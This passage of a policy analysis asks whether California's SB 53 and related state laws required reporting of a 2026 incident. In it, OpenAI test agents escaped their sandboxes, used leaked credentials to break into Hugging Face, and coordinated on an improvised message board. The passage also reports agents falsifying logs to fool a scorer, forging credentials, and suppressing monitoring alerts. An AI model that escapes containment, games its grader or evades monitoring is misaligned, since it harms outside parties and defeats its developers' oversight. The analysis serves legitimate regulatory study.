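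The record best supports three explanations. Reporting leaves safety decisions with the company, which made it less threatening than the duties that legislators dropped. The narrow definition removed most of the trade groups' remaining objections to its scope. Once California had enacted the duty, the desire for uniform rules made it the natural starting point in New York and Illinois. Confidentiality and earlier promises may have helped a little, but the small number of firms hardly explains why this duty outlasted the others.

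It is harder to say whether a broader duty could have survived, but legislators may well have given up more than they needed to. The best test is the July 2025 version of SB 53, which covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights and had no release ban to draw opponents' attention. It passed the Assembly committee 10–0. The trade groups objected to its triggers, among many other things, and nothing in Anthropic's letters suggests that the company would have opposed the bill over the triggers.

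## Did the laws cover OpenAI's 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face?

SB 53 probably did not cover the intrusion, although this is less clear than California officials suggested. It was the only one of the three enacted laws in force in July 2026, but the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they most likely would not cover a similar event next year either. SB 1047 probably would have required a report if Newsom had signed it.

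### The break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model could hack. It ran both models as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own using software tools. To measure their full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers. It kept the agents in sandboxes, test environments meant to be cut off from the open internet.

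According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on July 8. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to a Politico article quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper.

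Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without naming OpenAI as the source. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

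### What Cal OES said

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but in these remarks neither of them said which part of the definition the event failed to meet. A court could still disagree with Cal OES.

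The intrusion clearly falls outside the three categories that require harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they caused no known injuries, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

Whether the law covered the break-in therefore depends on the fourth category, deception of the developer, which has several conditions that are hard to apply. Much of the public discussion skipped this category. The Assembly's background paper for legislators said that developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED gave a similar summary. A reader of either would conclude that the break-in obviously fell outside the law.

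All of this assumes that the models count as frontier models. Arnold and Llerena treat both as such, probably correctly, but OpenAI's account of the incident describes their capabilities without giving the amount of computation used to train them. If neither was trained with more than 10^26 operations, no report could have been required, whatever the agents did.

### Testing the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions in July, before most of the facts were public, and found some doubt about each. METR's findings remove much of the doubt about deception but less of the doubt about catastrophic risk.

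| Condition | On the facts public in July | After METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Unclear | Yes |
| It used them against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable | Probably |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Probably | Probably |
| The manner demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Still doubtful, but easier to argue |

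In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR found that they had. Agents worked out how to make the record of their work show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries of this kind. The percentage is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and it warns that those tools were often unreliable. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but the statute sets no minimum amount of deception, and a false log is a very clear example of it.

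It is harder to say whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. They got past the controls on their internet access, but mainly by exploiting software flaws rather than by deception. In late June, agents had also used a forged credential to gain administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service, which comes closer to deception. The false records were aimed at the automated scorer that graded the test, rather than at OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to pass. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the transcripts and reject any agent that had cheated, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check.

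OpenAI could therefore argue that grading is different from monitoring, and that nobody can subvert a check that does not exist, but neither argument seems strong. Using a scorer to read transcripts and catch cheating is a form of monitoring, and transcripts are one of the main records a developer has of its agents' behavior. The phrase "to subvert" also refers to the deception's purpose, so it should not matter whether the deception worked.

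The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running is too broad. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, is meant to measure skill at exploiting software flaws, not to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that its designers had considered, let alone intended, an attack on a real company. OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as unintended, so it would have trouble claiming that it designed the test to elicit them.

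The case for reporting is weakest on the last condition. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from a catastrophe. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions more consequential, so these agents' skill at hacking should not be enough by itself.

The deception itself must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. If the deception includes only the falsified transcripts, the condition is almost certainly not met, because a few altered log entries are weak evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

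METR's account of the motive, however, gives the other side some support. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had said they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, describes the attack as an offshoot of a multi-day effort to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. On that account, the break-in was part of the deception. A court could then consider the whole episode, in which hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company with no human directing them. It involved two of the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, though on a far smaller scale.

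The word "demonstrates" also supports the view that the event was reportable, because an incident can reveal a risk without adding to it. But the increase in risk must still be material, and the law gives no baseline for measuring it.

Snow testified 16 days before METR published, when it was reasonable to doubt that there had been any deception and his reading was easy to defend. His reading is weaker now because it depends almost entirely on the catastrophic-risk condition. It is probably still the better reading, since linking a break-in at one software company to catastrophic harm takes a good deal of speculation, but a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report anyway.

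### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have applied to the intrusion because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he was not neutral, but the bill's text mostly supports him.

An event had to fit only one of SB 1047's four categories, and this one fits two. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test targets, not Hugging Face, so the models were autonomously doing something no user had requested. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they identified it in their reasoning as outside their assigned tasks. The event also fits the category for critical failures of technical controls, because the sandbox and the restrictions on internet access both failed. The categories for stolen weights and for misuse do not apply.

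Having several routes is not enough for Wiener, because all four also require the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, but the bill's category for harm by largely autonomous models does not require the target to be.

Risk arguably increased because hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills and other people's credentials were active on the internet for several days without OpenAI's knowledge. They were more likely to damage something important there than inside a sandbox. OpenAI could reply that any increase was theoretical, since the agents stayed focused on their test and showed no sign of targeting power grids or hospitals. The word "demonstrably" gives that reply some support, because it must exclude some claimed increases in risk. But SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material, and its definition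 had no exception for evaluations.

Wiener is therefore probably right, though he was more confident than the text justifies. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have fit the incident slightly better in that respect because it required only evidence of increased risk, though its threshold for critical harm was higher.

### Working out the dates

Suppose the event had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the breach. A 72-hour report would have been due on July 19 and a 15-day report on July 31. OpenAI's public statement on July 21 came two days after the first deadline and ten days before the second.

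The July 16 date is only an assumption. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's November lawsuit, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, OpenAI informed Hugging Face.

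Evidence of earlier warning signs could move the dates much further. OpenAI's report describes three occasions before the break-in when staff saw some of what the agents were doing:

| Possible starting point | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: an internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | May 29 | June 10 |
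| June 27: responders trace suspicious network activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 16: Hugging Face announces the breach | July 19 | July 31 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | July 23 | August 4 |

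OpenAI could not have discovered the Hugging Face intrusion before it happened, so the first three rows apply only if an official reads the earlier events in one of two ways. The official could treat everything from May onward as one continuing loss of control that OpenAI should have recognized early, or treat each earlier episode as a separate incident with its own report. The second reading is tidier because the May activity happened during training and the July activity during evaluations, and OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting some of the May activity to the later breach.

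Either way, the date would depend on what the company knew. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. That would be a decent defense if a company "discovers" an incident only when its managers understand it, but a much weaker one under a reasonable-belief trigger, because the responders already had the facts. METR's report cannot resolve this because its agreed scope excluded the company's response and everything before June 26.

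The choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline would have made little practical difference for the break-in itself. The attack was over by July 13, and Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, so officials would have learned the same news at about the same time under either deadline.

The deadline could have mattered for the three earlier episodes. A 72-hour report on any of them would have been due before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day report would have been due in time only for the first, and the report on the June 27 episode would have been due in the middle of the attack. It is unclear what Cal OES would have done with a report, since SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. Nobody had been hurt, so most of these events would have fallen outside SB 53's definition whatever the deadline. The case is good evidence that the definition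 is too narrow to catch serious near misses, but it supports a shorter deadline only if the definition is widened first.

### The other incidents

Several similar incidents came to light over the following weeks. The Assembly's background paper attributes the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test logs to a misconfigured test environment that left a path to the internet open. If so, they fit the fourth category even less well than OpenAI's case does, because a model that uses a connection left open by mistake has not necessarily deceived anybody. Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents, or a May incident, revealed by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German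 website.

The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the figure is right, a rule covering every loss of control, harmful or not, would have produced dozens of reports from OpenAI alone. The public has learned details of fewer incidents than that, but a state office could manage to read that many reports.

A later discovery may fit the fourth category better than the Hugging Face intrusion does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The monitoring belonged to the developer, and the exception for evaluations may not apply because the agents were in internal use. The remaining questions would be whether the agents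 used deception to interfere with the monitoring and whether the episode demonstrated enough risk.

### The state's lawsuit

California could act against OpenAI without an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

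The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Under the public-nuisance law, he argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public at large, including critical infrastructure. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct.

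Both laws are much older than SB 53 and are not specific to frontier models, and neither claim requires the state to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident. Leaving SB 53 out of the caption does not concede that the company complied with it. The state might still raise SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff use a violation of another statute as proof of an unlawful practice.

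OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The brief report that SB 53 requires would not have helped him much.

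The lawsuit is in tension with Cal OES's conclusion that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. Attorney General Bonta, who enforces SB 53, now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" and that the danger reaches almost anything connected to the internet. These allegations are not tied to SB 53's definition, and the legal standards differ. But if Bonta can prove them, the state will have a harder time maintaining that an event like this one is not reportable.

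## How could the reporting duty be widened?

Calls to widen the reporting duty began soon after the Hugging Face intrusion. On August 3, 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. However, developers that monitored for these incidents might still not have to report them to the state unless the amendment also added them to the list of reportable events.

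The request came in the last days of the legislative session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives the governor's deadline for signing bills as September 30, and that date passed with SB 53's definition unchanged. Newsom had separately issued an executive order on September 18, announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), and a group of experts began advising on changes to the state's AI safety laws.

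The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The California governor's summary puts "expand safety incident reporting" in the same recommendation as two much stronger measures: verified protocols for shutting models down and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The summary does not list new reportable events or propose a new deadline.

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7. Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both. AB 1 would revise SB 53 and has two sections on critical safety incidents, according to *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the new bills (Mowshowitz, 2026). SB 27 is mainly about slowing AI development. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working on the report's recommendations that month.

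| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July 2026 | Report thefts of weights and losses of control without waiting for harm; cover unreleased models; let agencies refine the rules and investigate |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation; monitor for intrusions into other parties' systems |
| Governor's report, November 2026 | Expand incident reporting; require independent testing; allow emergency shutdown |
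| AB 1, December 2026 | Revise SB 53's incident provisions; lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations; place outside evaluators inside companies |
| SB 27, December 2026 | Require monthly public reports on models and on how developers divide their computing power |

### Which near misses should count?

Arnold and Llerena propose the most ambitious test, which would base reporting on how much an event would teach the government or the public about risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Any event involving loss of control or deception would require a report, but other events could also qualify. They would keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

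This test has the right aim, but it would be hard to apply while the incident log is still incomplete. A developer would have to predict what would surprise an official, and an event that looks routine inside a company may surprise people outside it. Arnold and Llerena criticize the existing laws for relying on contested concepts, and "unexpected" could become another one. They propose letting an agency write narrower rules and revise them as it learns.

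The duty would be easier to follow if the law listed the types of events that developers must report. The list could include the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model's escape from its test environment, a model's unauthorized entry into an outside system, and tampering with the developer's monitoring. Developers would have to report these events even if nobody was injured, and they wouldn't have to predict whether an event could cause mass casualties. But a list will miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

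OpenAI's definition covers only one kind of incident. It fits the July intrusion well, but it would not cover the theft of a model's weights, or a model that disables its own developer's monitoring, because neither puts a third party's secrets at risk. It might also exclude an agent that took over a stranger's server to run calculations without touching confidential data. However, the word "could" seems to include some failed attempts, which a rule limited to successful break-ins would leave out.

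Listing types of event is probably the better starting point, provided that an agency can add to the list. The agency would also need to be able to remove entries, because Arnold and Llerena expect some types to become less worth reporting once people understand them.

### Models in training and smaller models

SB 53 already covers internal use, but it is unclear whether its reporting duty reaches a model that is still being trained. The law's findings suggest that legislators had released products mostly in mind, because they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

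Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research, which may strengthen the case for looking at models before release. Nathan Calvin welcomed this part of OpenAI's request, though he was rather sarcastic about the rest. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release.

AB 1's threshold of 10^25 operations could extend the reporting duty to many of the 2026 Claude models that used too little computation to fall under it now. Some very capable models trained with unusual efficiency would still fall below the threshold, but fewer than now.

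Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful AI without human input, as a catastrophic risk. This could widen the reporting duty even if the four categories of incident stay the same, because two of them depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model deceived its developer in order to train a successor, the incident might then be reportable without anyone having to connect the deception to 50 deaths.

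### A redrafted trigger

To see what a listed event might look like in a statute, take a model that gets into someone else's computers. The following clause is an illustration and comes from none of the proposals:

> A frontier developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an unauthorized entry has occurred. An unauthorized entry occurs when a frontier model that the developer is training, testing or using internally enters another person's computer system without the owner's consent, by getting past a security control or using credentials without authorization. The duty applies even if no one was harmed. "Frontier model" includes a model that the developer intends to train past the computing threshold.

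The clause uses Illinois's reasonable-belief trigger. The reference to credentials matters because the agents entered Hugging Face with other people's logins. The clause would not cover an agent that only reads a public web page or one that attacks a test target with the owner's agreement. Evaluations get no general exemption, because an outsider whose system a model enters is no better off if the developer was running a test.

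The clause covers only models that the developer itself is operating. If it also covered every break-in that a customer used a model to commit, a developer might have to report each ordinary cybercrime it discovered, often without having the relevant logs. But the current limit also excludes cases where an agent working for a customer breaks into a system without the customer asking it to. Legislators could add those cases separately if developers can identify them reliably.

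The July intrusion would clearly have qualified under the clause. It is less clear whether all three earlier warning signs inside OpenAI would have. The clause would not have covered one of them, the hijacking of an internal service, because the service belonged to the developer. A legislature that wanted notice before the break-in would also need to add an incident type for models that escape their test environments.

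### How a two-stage report would work

Arnold and Llerena's two-stage proposal, a simple notice followed by a thorough report, does not specify deadlines. A law could, for example, require the notice within 72 hours and the full report within 30 days of containment, but no later than 60 days after the notice is due.

At 10:00 a.m. on Monday, April 5, 2027, an engineer at an AI company finds that a model in testing has logged in to a university's server with a leaked password. The company cuts off the model's access and, on April 7, confirms that the model has no other way in.

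| Stage | Due | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10:00 a.m., April 8 | Which model and system were involved, whether the model still has access, whether the university knows, and whom to call |
| Full report | May 7 | How the model got in, how the company found and stopped it, and what it has changed |
| Outer limit if the incident is still not contained | June 7 | The full report with gaps marked, followed by updates |

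The notice should take about an hour to write, and the developer can write it without knowing why the model acted as it did. An official can still use it to decide whether to call the university that afternoon. If the developer later learns that the university had agreed to the test, it can withdraw the notice and explain the mistake.

The outer limit exists because the company largely decides when to declare an incident over. Europe's code addresses the same problem by requiring interim reports. An incident that threatened someone's life would still fall under the 24-hour rule.

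Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face breach would make a good template for the full report, and they go well beyond SB 53's four items. Some, which Arnold and Llerena credit to the researcher Stephen Casper, concern how alarming the event was: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how its safeguards differed from those on released models. Others concern the company, including how long detection took, whether similar events had happened before, and how quickly it told the victims. The rest concern whether harm is continuing and when the company plans to restart the tests.

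The question about similar events may be the most valuable on the list, because a company can describe one break-in honestly without telling officials that its staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

### Periodic summaries and power to ask questions

Less serious events could go into a periodic summary. For example, a failed attempt to enter an outside system might belong in a quarterly table but not require a notice within three days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a portal for periodic risk summaries, so this would only need a new section in an existing document. The table could count each type of event and describe any unusual ones.

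Arnold and Llerena cite METR's view that periodic reporting saves time and removes a reason to rush assessments before a release. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes how SB 27 would go further by making frontier developers publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators. The reports would cover models and how developers divide computing power between safety research and advancing capabilities. They could also include a count of incidents, but would be a poor place for details of an unfixed weakness because they are public.

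However, the company decides which incidents go in a summary, and it could put a serious one in the quarterly table. Officials therefore need the power to ask questions. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have narrow power to write rules about what companies report, and investigative power to get details that nobody thought to require in advance. New York's new office already has some of the rule-writing power, but Cal OES has neither power for most purposes.

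Rulemaking would also burden developers, because the definition of a reportable incident could change every year or two. Legislators could limit this burden by letting the agency add event types only within set subjects, such as stolen weights, security failures and loss of control, and by requiring notice before a change takes effect. Restricting the subjects would also keep the agency from turning a reporting law into a general duty to disclose internal research.

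### Could a small office handle the reports?

Bonta's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. Suppose five developers each had 80 reportable events a year, and an official needed two hours to check a notice and 40 hours to examine a full report. If every event required both, the office would need 16,800 hours a year, or more than nine full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each. If officials checked every notice but asked for a full report on only one event in ten, the total would fall to 2,400 hours, or about 1.3 jobs.

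These numbers are invented to illustrate why sorting reports matters more than the number received. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state must make sure it receives sufficient information about serious incidents. These two pieces of advice conflict unless officials can quickly separate serious reports from the rest.

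A workable rule would sort notices by what officials might need to do. They would look the same day at any incident that is continuing or whose victim does not know about it. Theft of model weights or a repeat of an earlier failure would always lead to a full report. Everything else could wait for the quarterly summary unless an official saw something odd in the notice, which requires someone who can recognize what is odd.

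Cal OES has begun to hire people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who contributed to the study by Ziosi and colleagues. Outside help may also be available. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws: SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors could do the careful fact-gathering that an incident like the Hugging Face breach requires. AB 1's embedded evaluators would have the further advantage of already being on site.

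The auditors would need to be independent of the company whose failure they were examining, and the state would still have to decide what to do with their findings.

### Would companies look less hard?

A wider duty could discourage testing and monitoring, so Arnold and Llerena favor minimum requirements. They would also let companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that finding a problem does not lead straight to punishment. They point out that the present system already discourages disclosure, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet.

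Minimum requirements help only if someone checks that developers meet them. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help here if it specified what developers must log and for how long. An embedded evaluator could then compare the logs with the incident notices.

Emergency shutdown powers make this incentive problem worse. Under the governor's recommendations, an incident report might be the first step toward an order to switch a model off. Officials now have few ways to act on an early notice, and this would give them one, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to describe the event as trivial. Penalizing concealment far more heavily than a prompt report of an embarrassing failure would partly remedy this. Promising that reporting would never lead to a shutdown would make no sense, since the power exists for the most dangerous incidents.

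### Leaks and sharing

Sending more reports to more people would increase the chance of a leak. The two-stage design reduces this risk somewhat because an early notice need not explain the method of attack. The full report would normally arrive after the company had contained the incident, though other companies might still have a similar weakness.

Arnold and Llerena accept that information can be hazardous and want clear confidentiality rules. But they argue that keeping reports within a state agency that has little authority imposes most of the burden of reporting but provides little of the benefit. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which may contain the information most relevant to national security. The federal government has the expertise to act on that information, but states often do not.

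They propose sharing selected information with federal bodies, companies exposed to the same weakness, and where possible the public, since outside experts helped greatly in understanding the July breach. They also suggest exchanging information with other countries. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information abroad under confidentiality agreements, and the UK's AI Security Institute could help assess the information.

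As a simpler first step, each law could add the other states' receiving offices to its list of permitted recipients, and all three states could accept the same notice. A developer would then submit one notice, and an official in Illinois could learn that California had received a report of the same failure without waiting for a published summary. The first office could keep the technical details to itself unless another office needed them.

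### Would wider rules favor large companies?

Large developers can spread the cost of logging, lawyers and an incident desk over billions of dollars in revenue, which start-ups can't do. AB 1's lower computing threshold could bring more start-ups under the rules. OpenAI's support for stronger rules therefore invites suspicion that it would benefit from the burden on smaller rivals. The Next Web cites a slightly different cynical reading from Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, who suggested that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

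Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier labs, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is strong for SB 27's limits on computing power, which bind the companies that have the most of it, but weaker for incident reporting, because the main expense is monitoring and much of that expense does not grow with company size.

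Exempting small developers from the one-page notice would save them little, and a small company's model can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as a large company's. It would be more sensible to cover their incidents but give them longer to file the full report, or let them use a registered auditor that the state helps to pay for.

### What could Washington change?

Outlines of two federal bills appeared on November 19. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy previewed the other bill, the SAFE AI Act. The summaries of both bills in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) do not mention incident reporting. The paper calls the prospects for federal legislation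 within a few months grim, but far from zero.

A federal floor would normally leave New York free to keep its 72-hour deadline and California free to add near misses. Newsom wants the same arrangement and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal ceiling would stop states from requiring more, and a federal law that overrode state reporting duties without creating its own would leave no duty to report.

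OpenAI hopes to get a national rule by another route, which it calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and those protections would eventually become the national standard. Calvin said this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and thinks it is likely to come in early 2027.

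The executive branch has been more interested in displacing state rules than in expanding them. But the state duties have survived Trump's December 2025 order, and Bonta's office was still monitoring compliance with SB 53 a year later. The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House don't displace the state duties either.

A wider California duty would also make it harder for a federal rule to count as equivalent to the state's. A federal law that copied California's current four categories might qualify now, but it probably wouldn't if the state added theft of model weights and unauthorized access to outside systems. Developers would then have to keep reporting to the state unless Congress expressly overrode its law.
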